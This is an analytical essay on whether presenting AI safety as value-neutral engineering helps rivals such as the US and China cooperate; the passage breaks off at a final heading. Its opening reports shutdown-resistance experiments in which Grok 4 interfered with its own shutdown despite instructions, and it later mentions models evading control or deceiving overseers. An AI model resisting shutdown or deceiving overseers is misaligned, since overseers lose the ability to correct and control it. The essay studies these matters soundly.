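# Does Presenting AI Safety as Value-Neutral Engineering Help Rivals Cooperate?

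## What it means to call AI safety value-neutral engineering

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. It has been a subject of international diplomacy since 2023, when Britain hosted a summit on it at Bletchley Park. Many people who want rival states to cooperate on AI safety present it as value-neutral engineering, like bridge safety, which people can work on together whatever their ideologies. Critics answer that safety work involves contested value choices, and that agreements which hide those choices break down later.

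Grok 4, a 2025 language model from xAI, interfered with its own shutdown in 72 percent of test runs, although the user had told it to allow the shutdown. Someone might argue that this share is too high and that the state may therefore forbid the model's release.

The sentence about Grok 4 reports a measurement. Calling the share too high sets a standard, and saying that the state may forbid the release assigns authority. The measurement alone doesn't support either claim.

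The measurement comes from a large set of experiments. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models worked through a list of mathematics problems, using a command to call up each new one. Partway through, a notice told them that the next use of the command would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems. As the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the results depended heavily on wording. When the user's instructions told the model to comply, resistance fell to zero in OpenAI's GPT-5 but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted in 2 percent of runs. Still, anyone with access to the models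 can repeat the runs, and a laboratory in Shanghai should get the same number as one in San Francisco.

Whether 72 percent is too high, or 2 percent low enough, depends on what the model is for and what people would give up to make it more obedient. Further runs can't settle that. Thorstad argues that different shutdown behavior may be desirable in different circumstances, and that some methods for making models easy to stop impose a "safety tax" in lost performance. He is also less alarmed by the experiments than Schlatter and colleagues are, and suggests that most of the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. Part of that disagreement is factual, because it concerns how much people can learn about a catastrophe from a harmless mathematics task. But two readers who agreed on the facts could still disagree about what rate of resistance to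 tolerate, or about how much evidence to require before acting, which philosophers call the problem of inductive risk.

Someone who accepts both the figure and the standard may still deny that the state should have the power to block a release. The developer, a court or an international body could hold that power instead, and the test results don't determine who should.

### Safety, alignment and the alignment target

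The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific survey with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and organizations. It defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction, but leaves open what counts as harm and how unlikely it must be.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or follow the rules it is meant to. The alignment target is the set of goals, rules or persons that the system is aligned to. Bengio and colleagues refer to "human intentions, values, or norms" and add that these may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A Chinese ministry and an American company can both endorse that definition while having quite different targets in mind.

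Alignment and safety do not always go together. A military system that faithfully serves its owners is aligned, but the opposing army has no reason to call it safe. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) also describes one conception on which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Alignment in that sense means little more than competence, so a government that offered a rival joint "alignment research" would be offering to improve the rival's products.

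The philosopher Iason Gabriel drew a distinction in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that underlies much of the later debate. The technical part of alignment is working out how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and the normative part is deciding which values or principles to build in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses a similar distinction from engineering, between "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" Its glossary uses "verification" to mean checking that the system was built right, whereas in diplomacy the word means checking that a party to an agreement keeps it.

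Gabriel shows that the question of *what* to align a system with has several possible answers, even with one user and one machine. The system could follow the user's instructions literally, like the power that turned everything King Midas touched to gold. It could instead follow what the user intended, what the user would prefer if better informed, what is good for the user, or what morality requires. These targets often agree, but they conflict when, for instance, a user asks for help with something that will harm the user. A system aligned with instructions complies, while one aligned with the user's interests may refuse.

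Gabriel uses the term "simple thesis" for the view that researchers can solve the technical problem first and then give AI systems whatever values they like. If this view is correct, American and Chinese researchers can develop the methods together, and each country can choose the values for its own systems later.

Gabriel doubts that the engineering can be separated from the choice of values. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Moral theories that tell people to maximize something, such as utilitarianism, fit this method easily. Rights fit it less well, because a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would raise the total. The method may therefore influence which values are chosen. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds the more practical point that data about different targets differ in cost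 and reliability, which affects which technical approach is feasible. Letting the system learn values from human conduct does not avoid the problem, since somebody must still decide whose conduct counts.

This is not a refutation, because Gabriel writes only that methods *may* influence which values people can encode, and he still treats openness to many values as a goal for designers. Methods have also changed since 2020. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) lists current techniques that include Constitutional AI, in which developers use written principles to generate feedback for training. This makes rule-like targets easier to state than they seemed when Gabriel wrote, though a model may still break a stated rule. Großmann also finds more than one difficulty in the *what*. Besides choosing a target, someone has to find out what people actually want, which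 can change over time, partly because of AI systems.

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) points out that separating the technical question of how to align AI systems from the "normative" question of which values should guide them offers no framework for choosing those values. Gabriel's minimalist conception of alignment may suit rivals better than a search for the best values. Designers tie a system to some plausible scheme of human value and try to avoid unsafe outcomes, without claiming to have found the right scheme.

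### Neutrality, usefulness and separation

People who defend the technical framing may be making any of three claims. The neutrality claim is that safety work is value-neutral. The usefulness claim is that describing it as value-neutral helps rivals cooperate. The separation claim is that rivals should handle technical and political questions in separate talks.

The claim that AI safety is value-neutral is about the work itself, so it can be tested by looking at what safety researchers do. The claim comes most naturally to those who hold what *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the "Engineering Conception", on which AI safety is a largely technical branch of safety engineering. A broader conception counts any effort to prevent harm from AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) disputes the neutrality claim, arguing that safety is itself a value and can't be understood in purely technical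 terms. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) uses "Presuming Value-Neutrality" to name the supposed error of framing a goal as purely technical when political, social or ethical considerations are part of it. Großmann gives an example in which researchers who set out to remove bias from a language system deleted its association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". The deletion is mathematics, but someone had to judge which association was a harmful stereotype and which was just the meaning of the word.

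Yet work can depend on values without being contested. Bridge engineers measure a load, choose a margin of safety and answer to an authority that can close the bridge. Their work looks neutral because few people still dispute the margin. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, appealed to a similar lack of dispute before government safety institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024. It granted that some of the issues before them were political but said that others were not, such as human control of AI, which it called "as much a Chinese as a Western concern". That is evidence of a shared concern, which is a good basis for cooperation, but it doesn't show that the work is neutral.

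The usefulness claim is about diplomacy, so only the record of negotiations can test it. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* supports it especially directly, with the claim that a joint venture confined to technical alignment research would need "minimal trust between the two countries". Daniel Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, argues more cautiously that the two countries could share the science of how models behave and how to stress-test them without shared rules or harmonized laws. But RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) judges nontechnical topics, such as risk-management frameworks or how to run a safety institute, less likely than technical ones to help China build better AI. If that is right, confining talks to engineering could lead rivals to the material they least want to share.

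Presenting AI safety as value-neutral engineering can help rivals cooperate even if it is not value-neutral. Suppose two governments agree on a common test of whether a model obeys a stop instruction from its operator. Because both delegations call the test pure engineering, nobody asks who the operator is. One side assumes it is the company that runs the model, and the other assumes it is the state. The framing has produced an agreement by leaving this political question out of the discussion, but the agreement might not survive if a state orders a stop and a company refuses.

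Even a neutral measurement may fail to bring rivals together because one of them distrusts the purpose of the talks, and better measurements would not remove that distrust. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

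The separation claim is a recommendation about procedure, so people who reject the neutrality claim can still accept it. Someone who thinks that values are involved throughout AI safety may want to discuss them separately because they need longer argument. The organizers of the Singapore agenda call it a scientific consensus, "not a policy document", and exclude research on AI policy. This limits what the meeting covers without implying that the remaining topics are free of values. The agenda still includes the question of whether one has built the *right* system.

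Advocates of separation also disagree about what to separate. Thorbecke wants to keep the safety talks apart from the economic contest so that neither side can use existential risks as bargaining chips. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes removing bargaining from the dialogue altogether. Each government would share its evaluations and its methods for dealing with specific risks, and neither would make its precautions depend on the other's. Both arrangements leave room for clearly political topics.

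### Diplomatic tracks

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track one talks are between governments, such as the US–China meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In track two, private experts meet without officials. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes track 1.5 meetings as unofficial but attended by some government officials. The Singapore exchange resembles track 1.5, since staff of government safety institutes took part alongside academics and company researchers.

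Both official and unofficial ("track two") talks can be technical or political. Government safety institutes can compare test methods in an official meeting, while Guest and Williams say that suitable subjects for track two include the "red lines" that AI development should not cross and the international institutions that countries may need. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) instead divides the work by sensitivity and assigns the less sensitive exchanges to track two.

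The tracks determine who can promise what. Private experts can agree on a finding and report it to officials at home, who may not listen. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, values the unofficial US–China meetings because they reduce misunderstanding. That is useful, but no participant can commit a government to stop anything.

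### Reaching an agreement and keeping it

A framing can "help rivals cooperate" by helping them reach an agreement or by helping them keep one under strain, such as a change of government, a trade dispute, suspected cheating, or a technical advance that makes the agreed limits more burdensome for one side. A framing that helps with one does not necessarily help with the other. Wording that lets each party read its own values into an agreement makes it easier to sign, but may leave the parties without a common answer when they later disagree about what they signed.

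Agreements also differ in how much they require of the parties. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals in parallel, from collaboration, in which they act together. Its example of coordination is a statement from a 2024 summit in Seoul, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI toward good uses. Its example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British safety institutes. The Seoul statement requires so little that it would be hard to break, and an agreement's survival counts in its favor only if a party could have gained something by leaving.

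Even when a demanding agreement lasts, the way its drafters described it may have contributed little. Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons, unrelated to framing, for rivals to cooperate on strategic technology: some risks can't be managed by one state alone, some projects cost more than one state can pay, and both sides may want to avoid accidental escalation. Where these interests are strong, rivals might have signed however the subject was described. The better test of the technical framing is a case where interests were mixed and the parties disagreed over whether the question was technical.

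## The case for a technical framing

In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, but left most of its agenda undecided. Writers in both countries proposed using it for narrow, largely technical work. They argue that rivals will make more progress if they treat part of AI safety as engineering, though none of them bases this argument on the claim that AI safety is free of values.

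Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, propose a modest, regular exchange of technical practice. It would cover "narrowly defined AI model risks that can be approached as technical problems", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could wreck critical infrastructure. It would leave out export controls on AI chips, Chinese access to American models, and any pressure on China to stop releasing its own models openly. The exchange would not aim for a treaty or shared norms, but it might lead to looser understandings that each government could support for its own reasons, like the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

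In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each side acts without waiting for the other. Each country gets better at building safe systems because its own security requires it, and the two adopt no common rules. Talks help by spreading good methods and letting each government see what the other is doing, and binding agreements would be welcome but aren't necessary.

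Xiao's essay *Beyond the AI Race*, which appeared the day before Trump's visit began, calls for work in narrow areas "where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared". Its four examples are exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, joint or parallel exercises on system failures, talks on terminology, and ways to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain.

The proposals differ over trust. Xiao sees its absence as the main obstacle and hopes small steps will rebuild a little of it. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss red lines only after such steps had restored a minimum of trust. Sheehan thinks trust between the two powers is currently unrealistic and also unnecessary. In Sheehan's view, American officials can still become confident that their counterparts understand a danger, because a long conversation tends to reveal whether someone has thought seriously about it. On this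 view, the dialogue could succeed even if relations did not improve, though Sheehan grants that people who understand a risk may not act on it.

### Four ways the framing could help

Advocates limit the agenda to dangers that both governments want to avoid. Xiao gives the example of an AI system that malfunctions and leads the other country to mistake the failure for an attack. Neither government gains from that, whatever its position on chips or Taiwan. A narrow agenda can also attract people who oppose most other dealings with the rival. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls, accepts safety talks with China as long as they leave those controls alone. But MacCarthy and Schonander, who cite his support, also report that he wants the talks to produce agreements constraining China's AI development, with modest constraints on American systems,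 and they reject that goal. Supporters of a narrow agenda can therefore want incompatible results from it, and their disagreement will surface once the talks have to produce something.

The technical framing also protects officials from political criticism. Xiao writes that talk of an AI race makes it hard to propose cooperation "without appearing to concede advantage". An official can defend a meeting of engineers about test methods more easily than a negotiation, because neither side gives anything up. Under Sheehan's rule against bargaining, China cannot offer safety measures in return for chips, so an American official who attends cannot be accused of trading away chips.

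Common measurements also help, because two governments that run the same test can compare results instead of relying on assurances. That was also the hope in 1958, when Western and Soviet-bloc experts met to work out how to detect nuclear explosions. MacCarthy and Schonander want governments to share testing protocols and methods of red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Sheehan wants them to compare tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade its operator's control.

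Such tests can be hard to share safely, because working out how to test for a dangerous ability may come close to working out how to build it. Sheehan gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and would share it even with an adversary. There is no agreed scale for weighing safety against capability, so officials would have to judge each exchange themselves. Sheehan accepts that they might sometimes have to fall back on discussing testing in general terms.

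Sheehan's account of Chinese regulation gives some support to the idea that rivals can share tools without sharing aims. Chinese regulators began registering and testing models to control information online, and later used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and to regulate companion chatbots. Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from these tools while rejecting the parts that conflict with free speech and limits on state power over companies. They would still have to find out what a Chinese "safety test" had tested for.

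Finally, regular technical work builds relationships that can help later talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists in the two governments to meet often, and perhaps to promise to contact each other between meetings when something urgent happens. The results depend heavily on who attends. In their account, the official 2024 meeting in Geneva drifted into politics and trade because the United States had sent technical experts and China had sent political and foreign-policy officials. The unofficial talks have apparently gone better. Xiao has observed that many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is heading, regardless of politics. This is useful testimony from an insider, but experts who join such talks are probably more inclined to agree than colleagues who don't.

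### The theory behind it

The belief that practical work can bring hostile states together has a long history. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist, gave it its best-known form, functionalism, in the 1940s. He proposed that governments hand particular tasks, such as managing a waterway or controlling a disease, to international bodies of specialists. He expected that people would come to value those bodies for what they did, and that cooperation would spread from one task to the next without first requiring agreement on sovereignty or ideology. In *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (1948), Mitrany complained that reformers were readier "to fight over a theory than to pull together on a problem".

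Functionalism predicts that governments will give up control more readily in technical fields than in security, and that success in one field will lead to cooperation in others. The early evidence went against it. *Introduction* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas's opening essay for a journal issue on experts and diplomacy, reviews studies in which governments guarded their autonomy as closely in technical fields as in security. They became less willing to coordinate once they understood what they stood to lose politically. This is a problem for anyone who expects AI safety talks to lead to wider cooperation. It matters less for the 2026 proposals, because they transfer no authority.

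Haas offers a different theory, based on epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognized expertise who share beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, a common policy project and normative beliefs about why that project is worth pursuing. The shared normative beliefs distinguish an epistemic community from a profession, so Keynesian economists may form one, but economists as a whole do not. Similarly, AI researchers as a whole are not an epistemic community, but those in both countries who fear losing control of advanced systems and want governments to test for that risk might be. Because members of these communities share normative beliefs, the theory does not support the claim that safety work is neutral. Haas even writes that scientists' involvement gives a "veneer of objectivity and value neutrality" to choices that remain political.

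On this theory, experts gain influence when leaders are uncertain. In a new and complicated field, leaders may not know what their country's interests are, and a crisis can make them realize this. They turn to experts, who explain the causes of the problem and the likely results of each policy, which may change what the leaders want. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, so their views outlast the crisis. When members of the same network advise two governments, both governments' policies should move in the same direction.

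AI in 2026 fits the early steps fairly well. Sheehan notes that even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. There was also a shock in April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the push for new talks to that announcement.

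If Haas is right, governments advised by the same network of experts should adopt similar policies, in terms the network supplied, while governments without such advisers should not. Similar policies in both groups would count against the theory. Haas also argues that experts lose influence when the evidence is ambiguous and they are divided, and that politicians then tend to settle the matter on political grounds. Earlier researchers found that working links between officials of different governments weakened as an issue became more prominent, which is discouraging for AI safety now that presidents discuss it at summits. Shared knowledge also does not always favor cooperation. Experts on international commodity agreements agreed that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempts at coordination collapsed.

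Haas and Mitrany would also expect different results from the same meetings. Mitrany put his hopes in the habit of working together. Haas cites Diana Crane's research on international scientific groups, which found that shared causal beliefs mattered more to the outcome than the channels through which the scientists worked. If that holds for AI, monthly meetings will not achieve much among engineers who disagree about whether loss of control is a real danger.

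The best-known case of experts bringing rivals together is nuclear arms control. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) traces the idea from a group of American strategists and scientists to the Soviet Union and into the 1972 treaty limiting defenses against ballistic missiles. No leader had experienced a nuclear war, so leaders based their expectations on theories and abstract models, which were influential because they looked scientific. The group was made up of several factions with enough in common to oppose their rivals. Its economists discussed strategy in formal, almost apolitical terms, which offended some critics. The American government nonetheless chose the group's ideas as its basis for negotiating.

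If this account is right, the idea should appear first among experts, then in their own government's policy, then in the rival's thinking, and finally in a treaty whose terms match the theory. Evidence that Soviet planners had reached the same view independently, or had signed mainly to save money, would weaken the account.

The case has two limits as a precedent for AI talks. The ideas reached Moscow only after the American government had selected them, so their transfer depended on a political decision. They also went from the United States to its rival, a pattern Chinese experts have said they do not want repeated. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, who supports exchanging evaluation methods but says China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States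 alone defines.

### Does expertise come before agreement?

In these examples, political agreement may have led to the shared expertise, rather than the other way round. Governments decide which experts may travel and whose advice to take, and they may let experts work together when they have already decided to get along. The two presidents agreed to hold a dialogue before their governments had settled what it would cover. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia in the 1990s, describes programs that a network of scientists and strategists supported. Many of the programs faltered anyway, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. If politics could end the programs, it may also have made them possible.

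Haas concedes that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen and to have someone to share the blame if it fails. He adds that these experts may still move policy toward goals the leaders did not have in mind.

The objection mainly weakens the more ambitious claim that contact among experts changes what governments want. It does little to weaken the argument from political cover, which assumes an official who already wants to meet the other side. Common measurements can likewise help governments that have decided to cooperate and need a way to do it.

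The timing alone does not show whether unofficial US–China talks helped prepare for the 2026 summit. The talks had been going on for years, so an advocate can credit them with doing so, but the Mythos announcement, only five weeks before the summit, gave both leaders an unrelated reason to act.

The content of an agreement is better evidence of expert influence. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, argues that realist and liberal theories of how the Cold War ended do not explain why Soviet policy changed in the way it did, and that some of the new strategic thinking came from the West. Economic weakness might explain why Moscow wanted better relations, but not why it adopted those particular ideas. For AI, such evidence would be a detail in an official text, such as a test design or a threshold, that experts from the two countries had worked out earlier and that neither government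 was likely to arrive at alone. A general promise to keep humans in control would not qualify, since any government could have written it.

Haas recommends comparing countries where an expert network was active with countries where it was not, looking at policy before and after its involvement, and asking which alternatives its advice ruled out. For the US and China, one could take topics on which the two governments have similar interests and compare those their experts have discussed with those they have not. Equal progress on both would suggest that the experts added little. This comparison would tend to overstate the experts' influence, because governments are likely to permit contact on topics where they already expect to agree. It would be more convincing to find that experts had persuaded a reluctant government, or that official cooperation had lasted through a political quarrel only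 on the topics where experts had kept in touch.

Researchers have done less of this comparative work than the theory needs. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the concept of epistemic communities had not developed much since 1992 and that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. A single case in which expert contacts and official agreement grew together is consistent with either explanation.

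## The case that the framing hides value choices

The main argument against the technical framing is that rivals who adopt it may agree only because they have not noticed what they disagree about. Its four premises come from different critics.

1. Safety work contains value choices.
2. People who present the work as engineering lose sight of those choices.
3. The disagreement they overlooked comes back when they apply the agreement.
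4. It then does more damage than an open disagreement would have done at the start.

The claim that safety work contains value choices is conceptual. Anyone can check it by asking what a safety decision consists of, and no negotiation could refute it. Whether people lose sight of those choices is an empirical question, because it depends on what researchers and negotiators notice. The two claims about what happens later are also empirical. The claim about damage is the hardest to test, because testing it means comparing an actual breakdown with a hypothetical open quarrel.

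Critics have written mostly about the value choices themselves and about researchers' blindness to them, and much less about what happens to agreements afterwards.

### Value choices in technical work

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner gave the best-known defense of the conceptual claim, arguing that people can judge machines and structures by the forms of power they embody as well as by their efficiency. In his most famous example, Robert Moses, who planned much of New York's road network, built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses. Winner saw this as a way to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, away from the beaches. Later scholars disputed the story, partly because the parkways barred buses anyway. Still, an engineer could have certified every overpass as structurally sound without asking whom it kept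 out, and the comparison between AI safety and bridge safety leaves out that question.

In another of Winner's examples, a technology hurt small farmers without anyone having to plot against them. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that made sense only for large farms, and the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. An AI safety test that only the largest companies could afford might reduce the number of developers in the same way. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applies Winner's view to AI and concludes that a system can be safe for everyone it affects only if citizens keep taking part in decisions about it.

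The AI researcher Andrew Critch reaches a similar conclusion from within the community that worries about human extinction. Critch argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effects depend on who receives it and what they do with it. A method that makes a model obey its user also lets the user order it to help build something dangerous. Companies adopt such methods almost at once to ship products faster. Critch wants technical staff to think through how businesses and governments would apply the research, but doesn't oppose doing it.

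Some of Critch's readers replied that this conclusion depends on a belief about where the danger lies. Someone who considers accidents a much bigger threat than misuse can expect more obedient AI to do good on balance, without predicting who will use it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* similarly argues that researchers who give AI takeover a low priority must think it implausible, since almost nobody wants one. Some disputes that seem to be about values are therefore partly about probabilities, and rivals can reduce that part of the disagreement by sharing evidence.

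The critique also has supporters inside the leading companies. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a "hidden value system" in current safety work. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, which also raises ethical questions. The refusal looks neutral, like the bridge engineers' margin of safety, because few people dispute it. But Laukkonen and colleagues think people can agree more easily on what a model should not do than on what it means to flourish. That gives rivals a reason to begin with preventing harm, even if deciding what counts as harm requires a value judgment.

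### How people lose sight of the choices

The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* describes how people might overlook the value choices in alignment work. Some researchers define alignment as getting an AI system to try to do what a person wants. This turns a vague worry into a problem that engineers can work on, but it assumes that the person's intention is clear and uncontested. OpenAI and Anthropic chose "helpfulness, harmlessness, and honesty" as targets. People or AI systems then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fit these targets, and the developers trained their models on the results. The outcome resembles an average of many interpretations, and an engineer who works with the resulting score can't see who disagreed or about what.

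*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the research, also warns that developers may expect the question of values to be settled once AI is capable enough, which would give them a reason to stop looking for an answer.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure what safety research leaves out by using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent and overtook ethics papers. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11 percent of the safety papers, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race, and none made it central. Silva concludes that the field has decided whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose merely as bias.

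Part of that gap follows from the definitions. Silva put each paper into a single category. Discrimination came under ethics, while misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk came under safety, so a paper mainly about discrimination would rarely count as a safety paper. The figures are good evidence that researchers have divided up the subjects, but weaker evidence that safety researchers have forgotten that the division involves values.

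Silva observes that the leading developers publish frameworks setting out which dangerous abilities in a model would trigger extra safeguards. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere included discrimination in theirs, so the other companies could have too.

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) gives the example of American export controls on advanced chips. The controls are mostly about competition with China, but people can also describe them as a safety measure because they limit who can build the most powerful models. However, rising tension between the two countries may itself make a catastrophe more likely, and Wang argues that treating the controls as safety policy hides this trade-off.

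### What happens when rivals apply the agreement

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* uses the phrase "alignment with human intent" in the European Union's AI Act to show how a hidden disagreement could resurface. "Alignment" can mean that a system performs tasks reliably, that it doesn't worsen social harms such as discrimination, or that it won't seize control from humans. Work toward one of these aims can set back another. Training a model to make fewer false statements helps against misinformation, but it may also make the model more aware of its situation and so better at deceiving its overseers. Because the Act does not separate these aims, an auditor might test whether a model can copy itself when the official who ordered the audit was worried about bias. If two governments agreed to test for alignment without separating these aims, they could run different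 tests and each truthfully say that it had carried out the agreed one.

Critics still need a reason to think a late dispute is worse than an early one. The most plausible is that the parties will have acted on the agreement by then. A government that has disclosed its test results or delayed a model has something to lose, and it may mistake the other side's different reading of the text for cheating. If the two sides had argued at the outset, neither would have given anything up, though they might not have reached an agreement.

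Critch's work on ambiguous words supports the claim that disagreements stay hidden but counts against the claim that they do damage later. In *consciousness as a conflationary alliance term*, Critch recalls about thirty conversations between 2008 and 2018 in which people explained what they meant by "consciousness". They gave seventeen different answers, and most were surprised to hear what others had said. Yet nearly all considered consciousness valuable. Critch calls this kind of coalition a conflationary alliance. It grows because its members understand its central word differently, and defining the word precisely would split it. In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work the same way.

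Critch also writes that groups which resist clarifying their central word tend to last longer. If the same were true of agreements between states, ambiguity would help them survive. The evidence is thin, because Critch reported the conversations from memory and gives no figures on how long such groups last. Moreover, members of a movement can use a word loosely for decades, but governments must settle on a meaning to decide whether a particular model breaks their agreement.

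A proper test would compare agreements that failed over an unnoticed difference with similar talks in which the parties stated the difference at the start. Researchers would also have to rule out cases where one party had stopped wanting the agreement and used the ambiguous wording as an excuse to leave.

### Who sets the agenda

Rivals may also leave a disagreement out of the talks on purpose, because one of them gains from its absence. Someone who can keep a subject off the agenda doesn't have to defend a position on it. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz gave the general theory of this in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963). They criticized colleagues who looked for power only in openly made decisions, and used the term "nondecision-making" for confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures.

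Calling a subject technical hides value choices partly because it determines who may speak. Engineers qualify, while lawyers, citizens' groups and people harmed by a system may not. Silva points out that AI developers, government safety institutes and research nonprofits now decide which risks get a benchmark and which failures require action. The Gradient adds that if alignment is exceptionally hard, the public seems to have good reason to leave it to the experts, some of whom work for companies that profit from AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the stronger charge that the technical focus helps AI developers and deployers evade accountability. As Britain prepared for the Bletchley summit, *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) objected that governments were already setting research priorities around a technical agenda that could not answer critical questions.

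Calling talks technical also determines which topics are out of order, so a demand for "technical, not political" talks can be a bargaining move. Under MacCarthy and Schonander's narrow agenda, for example, the United States would not have to justify its export controls, and China would not have to defend its open release of models. If Chinese delegates raised the controls anyway, the Americans could accuse them of politicizing a technical meeting. China could use the same rule to keep censorship out of a discussion of harmful models.

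Bachrach and Baratz's definition of power helps show when this suspicion is justified. They hold that one party has power over another only if their interests or values conflict and the other party gives way for fear of losing something it values more. If both governments prefer a narrow agenda, neither has forced it on the other. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether both do, since negotiators tend to ask only for what they expect the other side to accept. A government may drop a demand before the meeting starts, and it will then appear from the record that it never wanted the topic discussed. Bachrach and Baratz introduced nondecision-making in a critique of studies of community politics, but some of their examples of power come from relations between states, such as the quarrel between France and the United States over nuclear forces in the early 1960s.

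### Why hidden choices may do little harm

Most engineering standards contain value choices, and many still work across borders. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that people who work with radiation receive no more than 20 millisieverts a year, averaged over five years. Scientists can estimate how much cancer a given dose causes, but someone had to judge how much extra risk a worker may bear. China adopted the limit, while the United States kept an older one of 50 millisieverts. Specialists in both countries can still measure doses the same way and compare results. A critic who argues that cooperation on AI safety will fail because safety involves values has to explain why this standard did not fail.

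This may be because each country applies its radiation limit to its own workers, so different limits do not lead to accusations. Disputes are more likely when one government has to judge whether another has kept a promise, as with arms-control treaties that leave a key term undefined. If so, the technical framing would be fairly harmless when countries exchange test methods and riskier when they agree to mutual limits on AI development.

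Advocates can also reply that naming every disagreement first may prevent any agreement. If governments had to settle who may overrule an AI company before comparing tests for dangerous abilities, they would probably never compare the tests. An agreement that works for five years and then collapses might still be better than none, unless its collapse makes a later agreement impossible.

Open discussion might also show that the parties are closer than they thought. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds that different camps want many of the same outcomes from AI, despite their past conflicts. Some technical projects, such as filtering harmful material out of training data, serve several conceptions of alignment. Evaluations by outside experts can too, but they vary so much that two parties who endorse "evaluation" may have agreed on very little.

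As a compromise, Critch suggests keeping the shared word and saying openly that people mean different things by it. Two governments that agreed on a stop test, for instance, could record that they differ over who may give the order to stop. Nobody could then complain that the agreement had concealed the difference. But the officials who signed it would lose some political cover, because opponents at home could point to the recorded disagreement.

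## Two other views: leave reasons open, or look to interests

Older ideas in law and political philosophy resemble Critch's compromise, in which rivals keep a shared word and admit that they mean different things by it. These ideas suggest how two governments could agree on a safety measure without pretending that it is neutral. More skeptical writers think the wording hardly matters, because governments cooperate for as long as it serves their interests.

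### Agreeing on measures but not on reasons

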